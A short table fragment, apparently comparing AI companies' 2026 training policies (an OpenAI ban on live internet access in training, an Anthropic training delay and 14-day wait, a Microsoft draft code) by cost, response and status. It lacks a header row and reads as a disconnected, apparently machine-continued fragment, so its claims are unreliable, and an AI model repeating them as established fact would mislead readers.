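| OpenAI's ban on live internet access, in training (2026) | Small, because stored pages are a substitute | Free to choose their own rules | Still in force |
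| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait, before training and before research use (November 2026) | At least six weeks, then a few days per model | OpenAI proposed limits of its own | Delay until at least January; the wait is an experiment |
| Microsoft's draft code, before training (September 2026) | Nothing yet | Nothing to respond to yet | Not yet in use |
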